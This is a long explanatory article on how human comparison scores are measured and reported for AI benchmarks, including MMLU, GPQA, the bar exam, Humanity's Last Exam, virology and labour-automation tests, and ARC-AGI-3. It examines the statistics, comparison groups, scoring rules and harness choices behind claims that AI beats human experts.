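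*Gemini* (2023), a technical report by Google's Gemini team, gives a score of 90.04% on MMLU for the company's largest model and attributes the 89.8% figure for human experts to the benchmark's creators. An expert figure one point higher would have exceeded the model's score. In December 2023, Pichai and Hassabis announced in *Introducing Gemini* that the model was the first "to outperform human experts on MMLU". Google's product page showed 89.8% beside the models' scores with the label "Human expert", without mentioning that the figure involved guesswork.

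Gemini's lead of 0.24 points equals about 34 of the 14,079 questions in the test set. The margin of error from the choice of questions alone is about half a point either way, so the lead would be too small to be meaningful even if the human figure were exact. Gemini also had an advantage that exam candidates don't get, because it wrote up to 32 reasoned answers to each question and gave the most common one if enough of them agreed. Otherwise it gave a single answer without written reasoning. The result shows that Gemini was close to the target set in 2020, but it is poor evidence that Gemini beat experts.

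The answer key was also a problem. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts check 100 questions from each subject, and estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain errors, such as a wrong stored answer or two correct options. In virology, 57% of the questions checked had errors. An expert who got 89.8% of the sound questions right and matched the stored answer on a quarter of the faulty ones would score 85.6%, about four points below the "expert" figure.

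Faulty questions may lower a model's score less than that of a person who knows the subject. On professional law and formal logic, Gema and colleagues found that models did about as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones, or better. They think the models may have memorised the stored answers during training. A person who knew the subject would have no way to guess those answers.

### GPQA: experts who took the test

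In 2023, David Rein and colleagues created GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and tested people on it. They hired people who had or were pursuing a PhD in biology, physics or chemistry to write difficult multiple-choice questions. Other experts in the same field then tried to answer them. So did skilled people from other fields, who had unrestricted web access and spent more than half an hour on each question on average. The experts scored 65% and the non-experts 34%, with 25% expected from guessing.

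These two figures show that the questions are hard even for specialists and that a search engine doesn't help non-specialists much.

Rein and colleagues also give a higher expert score of 74%, which discounts clear mistakes that the experts recognised afterwards. The 74% is probably closer to what the experts knew, while the 65% is what they achieved under test conditions. A model that scored 70% would therefore beat the experts only if the lower figure were used. The 65% is the fairer comparison, because models' scores are not adjusted for careless mistakes.

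Developers usually report results on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that the experts answered correctly and most of the non-experts got wrong. The original experts' scores on this subset are not a fair baseline, because their correct answers helped determine which questions were included. In 2024, OpenAI tested a new group of people with PhDs on the Diamond questions, and they scored about 70%. The best models now score above 90%, so the claim that AI outscores specialists has much better support on this subset than on MMLU.

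### The bar exam: one score, four percentiles

In March 2023, OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers, with a score in the top 10% of test-takers. Researchers from Stanford and the legal technology company Casetext had run the exam, and Stanford Law School's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023) also put the score in the 90th percentile. GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400, with 158 out of 200 on the multiple-choice questions and 140 out of 200 on the essays.

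Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, tried to trace the percentile OpenAI reported for GPT-4. The organisation that writes the exam does not publish percentiles, and OpenAI's report cited no source. The most likely source is a chart for the February Illinois bar exam, which was similar to the Uniform Bar Exam. On that chart, 300 points is at the 90th percentile.

But most people who take the bar exam in February already failed it in July. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeating it. GPT-4's score is at about the 68th percentile on the chart for a July sitting.

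About 23% of July candidates are repeating the exam too. To compare GPT-4 with first-time candidates only, Martínez assumed that their scores follow a bell curve. He took the average from official data and worked out the spread from New York's pass rate. This put GPT-4 at the 62nd percentile. He then removed everyone with fewer than 270 points, the most common pass mark. Out of every 100 first-timers, about 31 score below 270 and 62 score below GPT-4. That leaves 69 who pass, and GPT-4 beats 31 of them, or 45%. (His abstract gives 48%, but his tables and main text give 45%.)

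| GPT-4's percentile among | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | 90 | 95 | 69 |
| July candidates | 68 | 86 | 48 |
| First-time candidates | 62 | 79 | 42 |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45 | 69 | 15 |

GPT-4's score is the same in every row, and the right row depends on the claim. The claim that GPT-4 could pass needs no percentile, since 298 is well above 270. A comparison with qualified lawyers needs the last row, where GPT-4 is slightly below the middle overall and near the bottom on essays. The 90th percentile is correct only for a group of mostly people who had failed before, which few readers of the headline would have had in mind.

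VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the researchers who ran the exam rejected this conclusion. The last two rows depend on estimates, but the gap between February and July comes directly from the Illinois charts.

GPT-4's essay score is also less certain than its multiple-choice score. Official graders are trained, use a detailed marking guide and practise on the same essays until their marks agree. Lawyers without that training marked GPT-4's essays by comparing them with good Maryland answers whose own marks were unknown. Martínez did not have the essays marked again, so the true score could be higher or lower.

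He did repeat the multiple-choice part and got almost exactly the same accuracy, 75.6% against 75.7%. But the instructions made a big difference. When he simply asked GPT-4 to answer the question, it got 70.9% right, which put it at the 48th percentile among people who passed. With the best settings and some worked examples, it got 79.5% right, and this gain of less than nine points moved it to the 82nd percentile.

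GPT-4 is now several generations old, and its percentiles don't describe current models. But any newer model's percentile would still depend just as much on the choice of comparison group.

### Humanity's Last Exam: a human score without a source

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 questions that the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Scale AI, a data company, released in 2025 because models had become too good at tests like MMLU. One question asks how many tendons a certain hummingbird bone supports, and another asks for a translation of a Roman tombstone inscription. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) report in *Humanity's Last Exam* that the best models' low scores show a significant gap between the models and "the expert human frontier".

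Measuring such a gap requires knowing how well experts do. In January 2026, Nature published a version of the paper by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a consortium of contributors (2026), *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Its results table lists only models, and the text describing the results gives no score for people. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed questions, and reviewers with graduate degrees checked and improved them, but checking a question with its solution at hand is very different from answering it without the solution.

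Press reports nevertheless give a human score. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* puts human experts at around 90% "in their respective domains". IntuitionLabs' *AI Benchmark Explained* also gives about 90%, but it cites two other websites for the figure rather than the researchers who made the exam. On another page, IntuitionLabs notes that the study did not directly measure an overall human score. The 90% may have started as a guess, and it should not appear next to a model's score, because it isn't tied to any known group of test-takers.

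It is also unclear what the 90% figure would mean, because that depends on how broadly "domain" is defined. The figure is plausible if a domain is a person's exact specialty, but the true figure could be far lower if the domain is all of biology. Even an ornithologist might not know the answer to the hummingbird question unless she had worked on the muscles of the tail.

The organisers' selection method also widens any gap between people and the first models tested. Contributors tested their questions on leading models more than 70,000 times, and only the roughly 13,000 questions the models failed went on to human review. If two equally good students each get a random half of a test right, and the teacher keeps only the questions the first student missed, the first student scores 0% on those questions and the second about 50%. The Nature article acknowledges that this filter partly caused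 the low initial scores of 2.7% for GPT-4o and 8.0% for o1.

GPT-5 has since reached 25.3%, and Live Science reports that the best result by 12 February 2026 was 48.4%, for Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. Newer models have very probably scored higher. According to the Nature article, high accuracy would demonstrate expert-level performance on questions of this kind, but without a human baseline nobody can say what score that requires.

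### How often human baselines are this weak

These four cases are famous, so they might not be typical. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examined language-understanding tests on which AI systems had apparently overtaken people. On SuperGLUE, a set of ten such English tasks, the best systems beat the human baseline on six, and people ranked eighth overall.

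On almost every task, people answered only a small part of the test that the systems answered in full. For BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage, the human score of 89.0% came from 100 questions, or 3% of the test. The highest system score that Declerck and colleagues list is 92.4%, which is within the human score's margin of error of about 6 points either way, so BoolQ alone can't show that the system was better than the people.

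Most tasks scored people's answers by majority vote, but one averaged their individual scores. This choice can change the figure reported as "human performance". If five people each get 80% of yes-or-no questions right and make their mistakes independently, their average is 80%, but their majority vote is right 94% of the time.

Working conditions also differed. The people whose scores set one baseline earned an average of $3.60 an hour, while those for several others earned $23.75. On SQuAD, a reading test, the organisers advised workers to answer five questions in two minutes. People received short instructions and sometimes 20 or 30 practice questions, whereas developers trained the leading systems specifically for the tasks. In chess, by contrast, Deep Blue played against the world champion.

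Some of the stored answers were wrong too. According to one BoolQ passage, shower gel is an acceptable substitute for shampoo. The question is whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel, and the stored answer is yes. A system can learn patterns like this from similar training questions, but a careful reader will answer no and be marked wrong.

Most of these defects make people look worse than they are, though majority voting makes them look better. Declerck and colleagues show that the published comparisons were unfair, but the systems may still have been better at some of the tasks.

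In 2025, Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines used to evaluate general-purpose AI models. They concluded that the usual methods were not rigorous or well documented enough to support firm comparisons between people and AI. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) cite this review in *STREAM (ChemBio)* when they criticise developers for claiming scores "above human average" without saying how expert those humans were.

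### Should AI tests have human baselines at all?

Some critics object to the comparison itself. In the University of Sydney's *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (2026), Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter argue that a good bar exam result suggests a student will be a competent lawyer because the exam was designed for people. They think a model's result measures only its performance on the exam. Burden gives the example of a dog, which would score zero on a written intelligence test because it can't read, even if the test works well for people.

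The objection is a good reason not to assume that a model with a lawyer's score has a lawyer's other skills. But the human score is still useful because it helps show how hard the test is. A score of 60% on a new set of questions could be trivial or remarkable, and comparing it with the scores of specialists and laypeople is one of the few ways to tell. This matters most for safety. A developer testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon needs to know whether its answers are as good as a trained biologist's or only as good as what anyone could find online.

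The cost of hiring specialists is a more practical objection, but a baseline doesn't need to cover the whole test. For Humanity's Last Exam, the organisers could draw 300 questions at random and give each one to a specialist who had not seen it. At half an hour per question, this would take 150 hours. If the specialists scored around 90%, the margin of error would be between 3 and 4 points either way. At $100 an hour, their answers would cost $15,000, not counting the effort of finding the right people, compared with the $500,000 in prizes the organisers offered for the questions. The sample would have to be random, and the models' scores on the same questions should appear beside the specialists' scores.

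### What developers should report

McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, AI companies and other organisations to write STREAM, a checklist for reports on tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. A developer that uses a human baseline should describe:

- who the people were and how it recruited them
- how they scored, with statistics, and how their test differed from the model's
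- how it got them to perform, which would include matters such as time limits, tools and pay

Under the checklist, a developer without a human baseline should explain why one was unsuitable or impractical and offer another point of comparison. The developer should also report how many times it ran the test and how uncertain the model's score is. McCaslin and colleagues say that much of the checklist would suit other subjects, such as cybersecurity.

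Developers' reports fell short of this in 2025. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares reports on three leading models from that spring with the checklist. All three developers gave some of the recommended details, but many appeared inconsistently and a few were missing from every report. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a later proposal, also calls for trying out a test and calibrating its baselines before using it on models.

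STREAM covers only what developers disclose, so a report could meet every requirement and still describe a bad baseline. Even so, disclosure would have changed how people read some of the figures above. Google would have had to explain that its "human expert" was an estimate based partly on guesses, and OpenAI would have had to say which test takers it compared GPT-4 with when it placed the model in the top 10%.

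## Beating experts on a test and doing the experts' work

Even a carefully measured expert score shows only how well specialists answer test questions, which is a small part of their work. In two pairs of studies, one pair in biology and the other in office and freelance work, AI matches or beats many experts on one measure but does much worse on the other.

### A hard test for virologists

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which Götting and colleagues published in 2025, consists of questions about solving practical problems in a virology laboratory. AI developers use it as a safety test because a model that can help a researcher with a failed experiment might also help someone who wants to cause harm. To get credit for a question, the test-taker has to pick all the correct statements from a list and no incorrect ones.

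The virologists who took the test answered questions in their own specialties and could search the internet, but they averaged about 22%. OpenAI's model o3 scored about 44% and beat 94% of them. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a version with 279 questions and gives a similar expert score of 21.1% for the 107 questions without images.

This baseline is better than most, since specialists took the test in their own fields. But the strict scoring magnifies differences, as it did in Humanity's First Exam. If each question has five statements and errors are independent, judging 85% of the statements correctly instead of 74% doubles the score from 22% to 44%. And although o3 beat nearly all the experts, it wasn't reliable, since it still got more than half of the questions wrong.

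### The same models in the hands of beginners

o3 was also one of the models available in a randomised trial that tested whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, describe how 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks in the summer of 2025. They had 39 sessions of four hours each. Chance decided who could use AI models as well as the internet (77 people) and who had only the internet (76 people). The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

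The main measure, which the researchers registered in advance, was whether a participant completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%).

This doesn't contradict the VCT result. The VCT compares a model's answers with those of virologists, on questions that virologists wrote, while the trial compares the hands-on work of beginners who have AI with that of beginners who have a search engine. A model could outscore every virologist and still be of little use to a beginner who doesn't know what to ask or can't recognise a wrong answer.

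Hong and colleagues found signs of such problems. On one task, the models often gave wrong information, and participants with AI chose the right materials about as often as those without it. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows how to do something. The AI users also lost some confidence in the models between weeks two and eight, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them.

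But the participants may also have used the models badly. They had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image for it to analyse. We can't tell from the trial how much of the gap comes from the test overstating the models' abilities and how much from beginners not using them well. People who used AI more were no more successful on the one task where the researchers could check this, so using it more might not have helped.

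### What nine successes can show

Only nine people completed the core sequence, so the main result is very imprecise. The completion rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. That range includes both a drop of about three quarters and an increase to more than double.

Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the actual rate without AI was 6.6%. At that rate, they calculated that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the completion rate to about 12%. The trial would have missed even a tripling of the odds about a quarter of the time. It is therefore weak evidence that AI made no difference to the full sequence.

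The researchers later combined the results of all five tasks. People with AI had done better on four of them, most clearly on cell culture, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without it. From the combined data, the researchers estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 30% of beginners would succeed at a task without AI, the best estimate is that 43% would succeed with it, but anything from 22% to 79% is plausible. The researchers put the chance that AI helps at all at about 86%.

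The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked within the tasks. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the same people are counted at every step. If a few more people in one group start well, that group can lead for many steps in a row. Still, tracking steps is useful when so few people finish, because a count of finished work doesn't distinguish someone who almost succeeded from someone who never started.

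Neither study settles how dangerous current models are. Participants in the trial didn't have to get materials or set up a laboratory, which made their task easier than the real one, but they also weren't allowed to ask anyone for help. One of the trial's two funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, although the funders had no authority over the design and the assessors didn't know which group each sample came from.

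The models have also improved since 2025. The *Beam Model Technical Report* ranks its model among the best on the VCT's text questions, but warns that the test measures knowledge, not the ability to carry out a misuse from start to finish. No published laboratory trial seems to have repeated the experiment with 2026 models, and a higher VCT score can't substitute for such a trial.

### Office work, judged blind

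OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) gets closer to real work by comparing finished products instead of answers. It covers the 44 occupations that earn the most in total and consist mostly of computer work, within the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US economic output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work and produced a finished product for each. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment company prepares a price quote for a client.

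Other professionals from the same occupation then compared the human and AI work without being told which was which. The blinding was imperfect, because models have recognisable styles and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Two graders agreed 71% of the time.

At launch, the best model was Claude Opus 4.1. Graders rated its work as good as the professional's or better in 47.6% of comparisons. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, February 2026) reported a top score of 74% for GPT-5.2 Pro, made up of 60% wins and 14% ties.

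More recent results come from an adapted version by Artificial Analysis, which ranks models against one another with Elo ratings. GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points lower than GPT-5.6 Sol (Artificial Analysis, 2026). On the usual Elo formula, Astra would win about 44% of comparisons with Sol. Astra also took about half as many turns per task, so it may have done less work. These ratings don't show how either model compares with a professional, because the adapted version doesn't use the work professionals produced.

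### Freelance projects, judged as a client would

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) uses jobs that people have already done for money. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, which also made Humanity's Last Exam, bought most of the index's 240 projects from freelancers on Upwork. Each project comes with the brief, the files the freelancer worked from and the finished product. One project is to make a 3D model of a pair of earbuds and five short animations of their features.

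In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) had three graders compare the AI's work on each project with the freelancer's. The AI passes a project if most graders think that its work meets the brief as well as the freelancer's and that a reasonable client would accept it. Its automation rate is the share of projects it passes.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320, of which 220 count towards the published scores | 240 |
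| Typical products | Reports, spreadsheets, slides | Designs, 3D models, video, audio |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Average time per judgement | Over an hour | 11 minutes |
| Best score at launch | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Best score since | 74% | 15.8% |

In the latest RLI result, Claude Fable 5 passed 38 of 240 projects (15.8%), according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1%. The difference is unimportant because the margin of error with 240 projects is 4 to 5 points either way.

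Some of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% since launch comes from better test conditions. In the first round, the models had an hour per project and little of the right software. Fable 5 had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI agent that criticised its work until it improved. Its budget was $150 per project, while the runner-up, Opus 4.8, had $50 and scored 8.3%. The Center for AI Safety says Fable 5 got more because it costs more per unit of text and would otherwise have run out of money on most projects. The new conditions are probably closer to how people use these systems.

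### Why the scores are so far apart

When the two tests launched, GPT-5 scored 39% on GDPval and 1.7% on the RLI, although both compare AI work with the work of experienced people.

GDPval and the RLI probably give different results mainly because they test different kinds of work. Brand and Burnham describe GDPval as mostly research and writing, while the RLI favours multimedia because graders have to be able to see or hear the finished work. The mix of tasks can decide the score, as the weights can in a composite index. A model that succeeds at 60% of written tasks and 3% of multimedia tasks would score about 54% on a benchmark that is nine-tenths written work and about 9% on one that is nine-tenths multimedia.

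Patwardhan and colleagues wanted to cover the occupations that earn the most. Mazeika and colleagues argue that earlier benchmarks concentrate on software, research and writing, where models already do well, and that the freelance market is much more varied. Scale AI adds that freelance projects are complete pieces of work with a clear brief and a price, so they best show what AI can do alone. But the RLI covers only 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. For example, it leaves out back-end programming because graders can't easily judge it in a web browser, and leaving it out probably lowers the models' scores.

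A larger study, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), collected over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from a US government list of occupations. It found that AI had mostly improved gradually across many tasks at once, with little sign of sudden jumps in a few. This supports the impression from GDPval of steady progress on office work, but because the study covers only text, it can't be used to predict when AI will make good animations.

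Length alone can't explain why the RLI is harder than GDPval. RLI projects do take people about four times as long on average, and on GDPval, models did best on tasks that take people under two hours and worse as tasks got longer. But within the RLI, the success rate doesn't fall with length and, if anything, rises slightly. Transcribing a piece of music can be quick for a skilled person and still be beyond current models, while models can finish in minutes some coding jobs that take people hours.

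Missing information can't explain the difference between the two benchmarks either, because both supply everything needed for the task. It matters more for the difference between either test and a job. Patwardhan and colleagues rewrote their tasks with less than half the text, leaving out details such as where to find a figure or what format to use. GPT-5 then did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. Employees have to do this all the time, often by asking a colleague, but neither benchmark lets the AI ask questions.

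### Losing to an expert and still being useful

The two benchmarks also differ in what counts as success, but that probably doesn't explain the gap. A product can lose to a professional's and still be good enough to use. Patwardhan and colleagues had additional professionals rate a sample of GPT-5's losing products. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and in another 23% the raters preferred GPT-5's work to the professional's. The remaining 48% or so were for work that was acceptable but worse than the professional's.

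If a model loses 60% of its comparisons and the losses divide in the same way, about 83% of its products are usable. A test of acceptability alone would therefore give a higher score than GDPval does. The RLI is stricter than such a test because it also requires the AI's work to meet the brief as well as the freelancer's does.

A win rate counts a catastrophic mistake the same as a minor formatting flaw. About 3% of the ratings of GPT-5's losing products were "catastrophic", which means work that would do real harm, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. At a 60% loss rate, that is 1.8% of all its products. If a catastrophic mistake costs $20,000, the expected cost is $360 per task, about what the client saves by not paying a professional, whose work on these tasks costs $361 on average. Professionals make serious mistakes too, but this analysis covered only GPT-5's work, so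 it doesn't show how often.

Mazeika and colleagues report that the RLI's graders agreed 94.4% of the time, compared with 71% on GDPval, but agreement is easy when almost everything fails. Two graders who each passed 2.5% of the products at random would agree about 95% of the time. The high figure is therefore little evidence that the graders can recognise the few acceptable products, and this matters more as the models improve. Mazeika and colleagues did check every AI product marked as a success, which should have caught most wrongly accepted work. They also expect agreement to fall as AI products get more complex.

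AI can't yet replace the human graders. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until its average score for older models matched the human graders' average. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9% and Opus 4.8 a score of 18.8%, while people gave them 6.3% and 8.3%. It ranked the models in nearly the right order, but these scores were two to three times too high. In one project, GPT-5.5 had delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator, although its actual 3D model of the room was crude. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and current AI systems are still poor at using 3D software.

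### Saving an expert's time

Most professionals who use AI check its work, and checking takes time. On GDPval's public tasks, the professional's work takes 404 minutes on average, and GPT-5 is about 90 times as fast. But an expert needs 109 minutes to review the result. If the work isn't good enough, which Patwardhan and colleagues assume happens whenever it fails to beat the professional's, the expert does the task from scratch. With a success rate of 39%, the average time is

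4 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

which makes the expert only 1.12 times as fast as without AI. GPT-4o, an older model that succeeded on 12.5% of the tasks, made the expert slower.

These calculations slightly understate the time AI saves, because an expert can often repair a bad draft faster than start again, and because a human colleague's work would also take time to check. But they show why a higher win rate doesn't translate directly into productivity. If a model's work were good enough 74% of the time and nothing else changed, the expert would be about 1.8 times as fast. With a model that never failed, the expert would be 3.6 times as fast, because checking would still take 109 minutes. To go faster than that, the expert has to check less, which is only safe if the model rarely makes serious mistakes or the mistakes are easy to spot.

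In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should test people and AI together much more often, because tests of AI alone don't measure how well they perform as a team. They cite research in which making an AI more accurate made the human-AI team less useful, because people found it harder to predict when the AI would be wrong. They would still use cheap tests of AI alone for screening and reserve expensive trials with real people, such as the virology trial, for systems close to release.

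Neither work benchmark measures whole jobs, and both research teams accept this. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that GDPval leaves out work that depends on talking to people or on unwritten knowledge. They see GDPval as an early indication of what AI could do, since economic statistics change only after businesses adopt AI. Mazeika and colleagues say that even an AI with a perfect score on the RLI might do worse than people at work the benchmark excludes, such as tutoring and managing projects. Brand and Burnham expect AI to become more useful as scores on either benchmark rise, but mainly as an assistant to which people delegate separate tasks. People would then spend more of their time planning and checking.

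AI may also change the work itself. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that clients were combining tasks in new ways and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. OpenAI has a commercial interest in that finding, but it points to a limit of both benchmarks, which measure how well AI does a fixed set of past tasks. Clients who have AI may stop paying for some of those tasks and start asking for others.

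## ARC-AGI-3: counting moves against human players

ARC-AGI-3, which the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, compares AI with people at games that neither has seen before, whereas GDPval and the Remote Labor Index compare AI with people who have years of practice at the work. Like the earlier tests in its series, it grew out of Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills. Those tests used static puzzles, while this one uses small video games and counts the moves a player needs to complete them.

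The foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes 135 games. The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells, and the player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the controls do or how to win. Nothing happens between moves, so quick reflexes don't help. The designers avoided letters, numbers and familiar symbols. Except for some easy first levels, they aimed to make each level hard enough that random moves would solve it no more than once in 10,000 tries. Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine ideas from the earlier ones.

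ARC Prize published 25 of the games as a demonstration. It uses another 55, the "semi-private" set, to test leading models, and reserves the remaining 55 for a competition. The AI scores below are for the semi-private set unless stated otherwise.

### Who the human players were

ARC Prize recruited 486 members of the public, without selecting them for skill, to try 414 candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. They earned $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished, and had at most 30 minutes per game. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two of them completed every level.

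ARC Prize's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games rests on that rule, so it doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for the 25 public games. All 10 people who tried one game finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished another. Across all 25, people finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%.

As The Decoder pointed out at the launch, the human 100% and the AI scores are not on the same scale. The human figure is the share of games that at least two people could finish, while the AI scores also depend on how many moves the AI used. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's records that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

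To get 100%, an AI has to use as few moves as a reference player. For each level, ARC Prize ranks the people who completed it by their number of moves and uses the middle one as the reference. If two people share the middle, as when only two completed the level, it picks the one who used more moves. People who didn't complete the level don't count, so on a hard level the reference player is better than a typical tester.

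### One level, then a whole game

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives this rule for each completed level:

level score = (reference player's moves ÷ AI's moves)², up to a maximum of 1.15

If the reference player needs 30 moves and the AI needs 40, the ratio is 0.75 and the AI scores the square of that, about 56%. An AI that takes twice as many moves as the reference player scores 25%. ARC Prize squares the ratio because it thinks 50% would be too generous for such inefficient play. Squaring reflects a judgement about how much inefficiency matters, and it makes an AI that is somewhat less efficient than people look far behind them.

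Only moves count, so the AI can reason for any length of time between them. In official tests, ARC Prize stops an AI once it has used five times as many moves on a level as a person. A completed level is therefore worth at least about 4%, and an unfinished one is worth nothing.

Later levels count more because the first ones are meant to be easy. The complete example below has only five levels to keep it short.

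| Level | Weight | Reference player's moves | AI's moves | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 16 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 12 | 12 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 20 | 10 | 1.15 | 3.45 |
| 4 | 4 | 30 | 40 | 0.5625 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 5 | 45 | not completed | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 7.95 and the weights add up to 15, so the AI scores 53% for the game. On level 3, it would have scored 4 without the cap. The last level carries a third of the weight, so even perfect play on the other four levels could not earn more than 67%. No game score can exceed 100%, and the total score is the average of the game scores.

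### The April revision

Under the original rules, the reference was the second most efficient player on each level and the cap was 1. ARC Prize changed both in April 2026 after finding two problems. On one level, an unlucky early choice could rule out the shortest solution, so a demanding reference partly measured luck. A player could also beat the reference easily on every level but one and still score less than 100%. With the new cap of 1.15, very efficient play on some levels can make up for a bad one. In the example above, the old cap would lower the game's score from 53% to 50%.

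At launch, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best score, 0.37%, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0.25%. In the revised version of *ARC-AGI-3*, the same Opus 4.6 model has the best score, 0.50%, which is double its score at launch.

The higher cap can explain only a small part of this, because it adds at most 15% to a level's score. (The technical report's formula applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 32%, but the scoring documentation sets the maximum at 1.15.) The new reference player probably explains most of it. Because of the squaring, the AI's score doubles if the reference player needs 41% more moves. ARC Prize also released new versions of 15 public games with the new rules, and any similar changes to the semi-private games would have affected the scores.

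ARC Prize called the overall effect marginal, at about half a percentage point, but that matters when every model scores below 1%. The effect also differs between levels. If only two or three people completed a level, the second most efficient player is the reference under both rules. This is true of the last and most heavily weighted level in five of the 25 public games.

### GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses

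Scores soon rose far above 1%. Anthropic's newer model reached 30.2% in July, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The Standard harness is the same for every developer. The model can leave notes for itself in its replies, but the harness discards the private reasoning behind each move. According to OpenAI, the version in use in July also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A screen has 4,096 cells, so the conversation could hold about 40 screens at most. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own memory features. For Astra, it keeps the private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the conversation when it gets long.

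| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline figures come from different effort settings. Changing only the harness changes the score by 36 points at maximum effort and 45 points at high effort. With the Standard harness, Astra did better with no private reasoning than with a little. Perhaps without private reasoning it did its thinking in its replies, which the harness keeps. The result may also be partly due to chance, because ARC Prize runs each test only once. For the same reason, the gap between 98.6% and 99.9% means little.

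The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects a comparison that many outlets, including The Next Web, had published. The outlets compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large improvement over Sol.

### Which harness is fair?

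OpenAI had objected to the Standard harness in July, after Sol's low score. OpenAI's models learn to build on their earlier private reasoning, and they keep it when people use them in ChatGPT or Codex, the company's coding tool. Under the Standard harness, Sol lost that reasoning and had to work out the game again on every move. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed long conversations, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

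According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that standard settings keep comparisons between developers fair. The Decoder also describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had used an older type of interface that lacked some features. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness alone.

Early tests gave good reason to be wary of special software. Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a version of one public game by itself and 97.1% with a harness from Duke University. On another game, it scored 0% with or without that harness. A high score with hand-built software may therefore reflect the designers' skill more than the model's ability. But OpenAI didn't create its memory features for these games, and the technical report predicted that developers would build the most general ideas from harnesses into their own products.

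The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, because a human player also remembers what she was thinking one move ago. To compare developers, we need to test either every model on the Standard harness or each model on its own developer's adapter. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the objection that rivals have no access to OpenAI's adapter, which is a good reason not to compare Astra's 99.9% with the rivals' Standard scores. ARC Prize now plans to report both kinds of result with clear labels.

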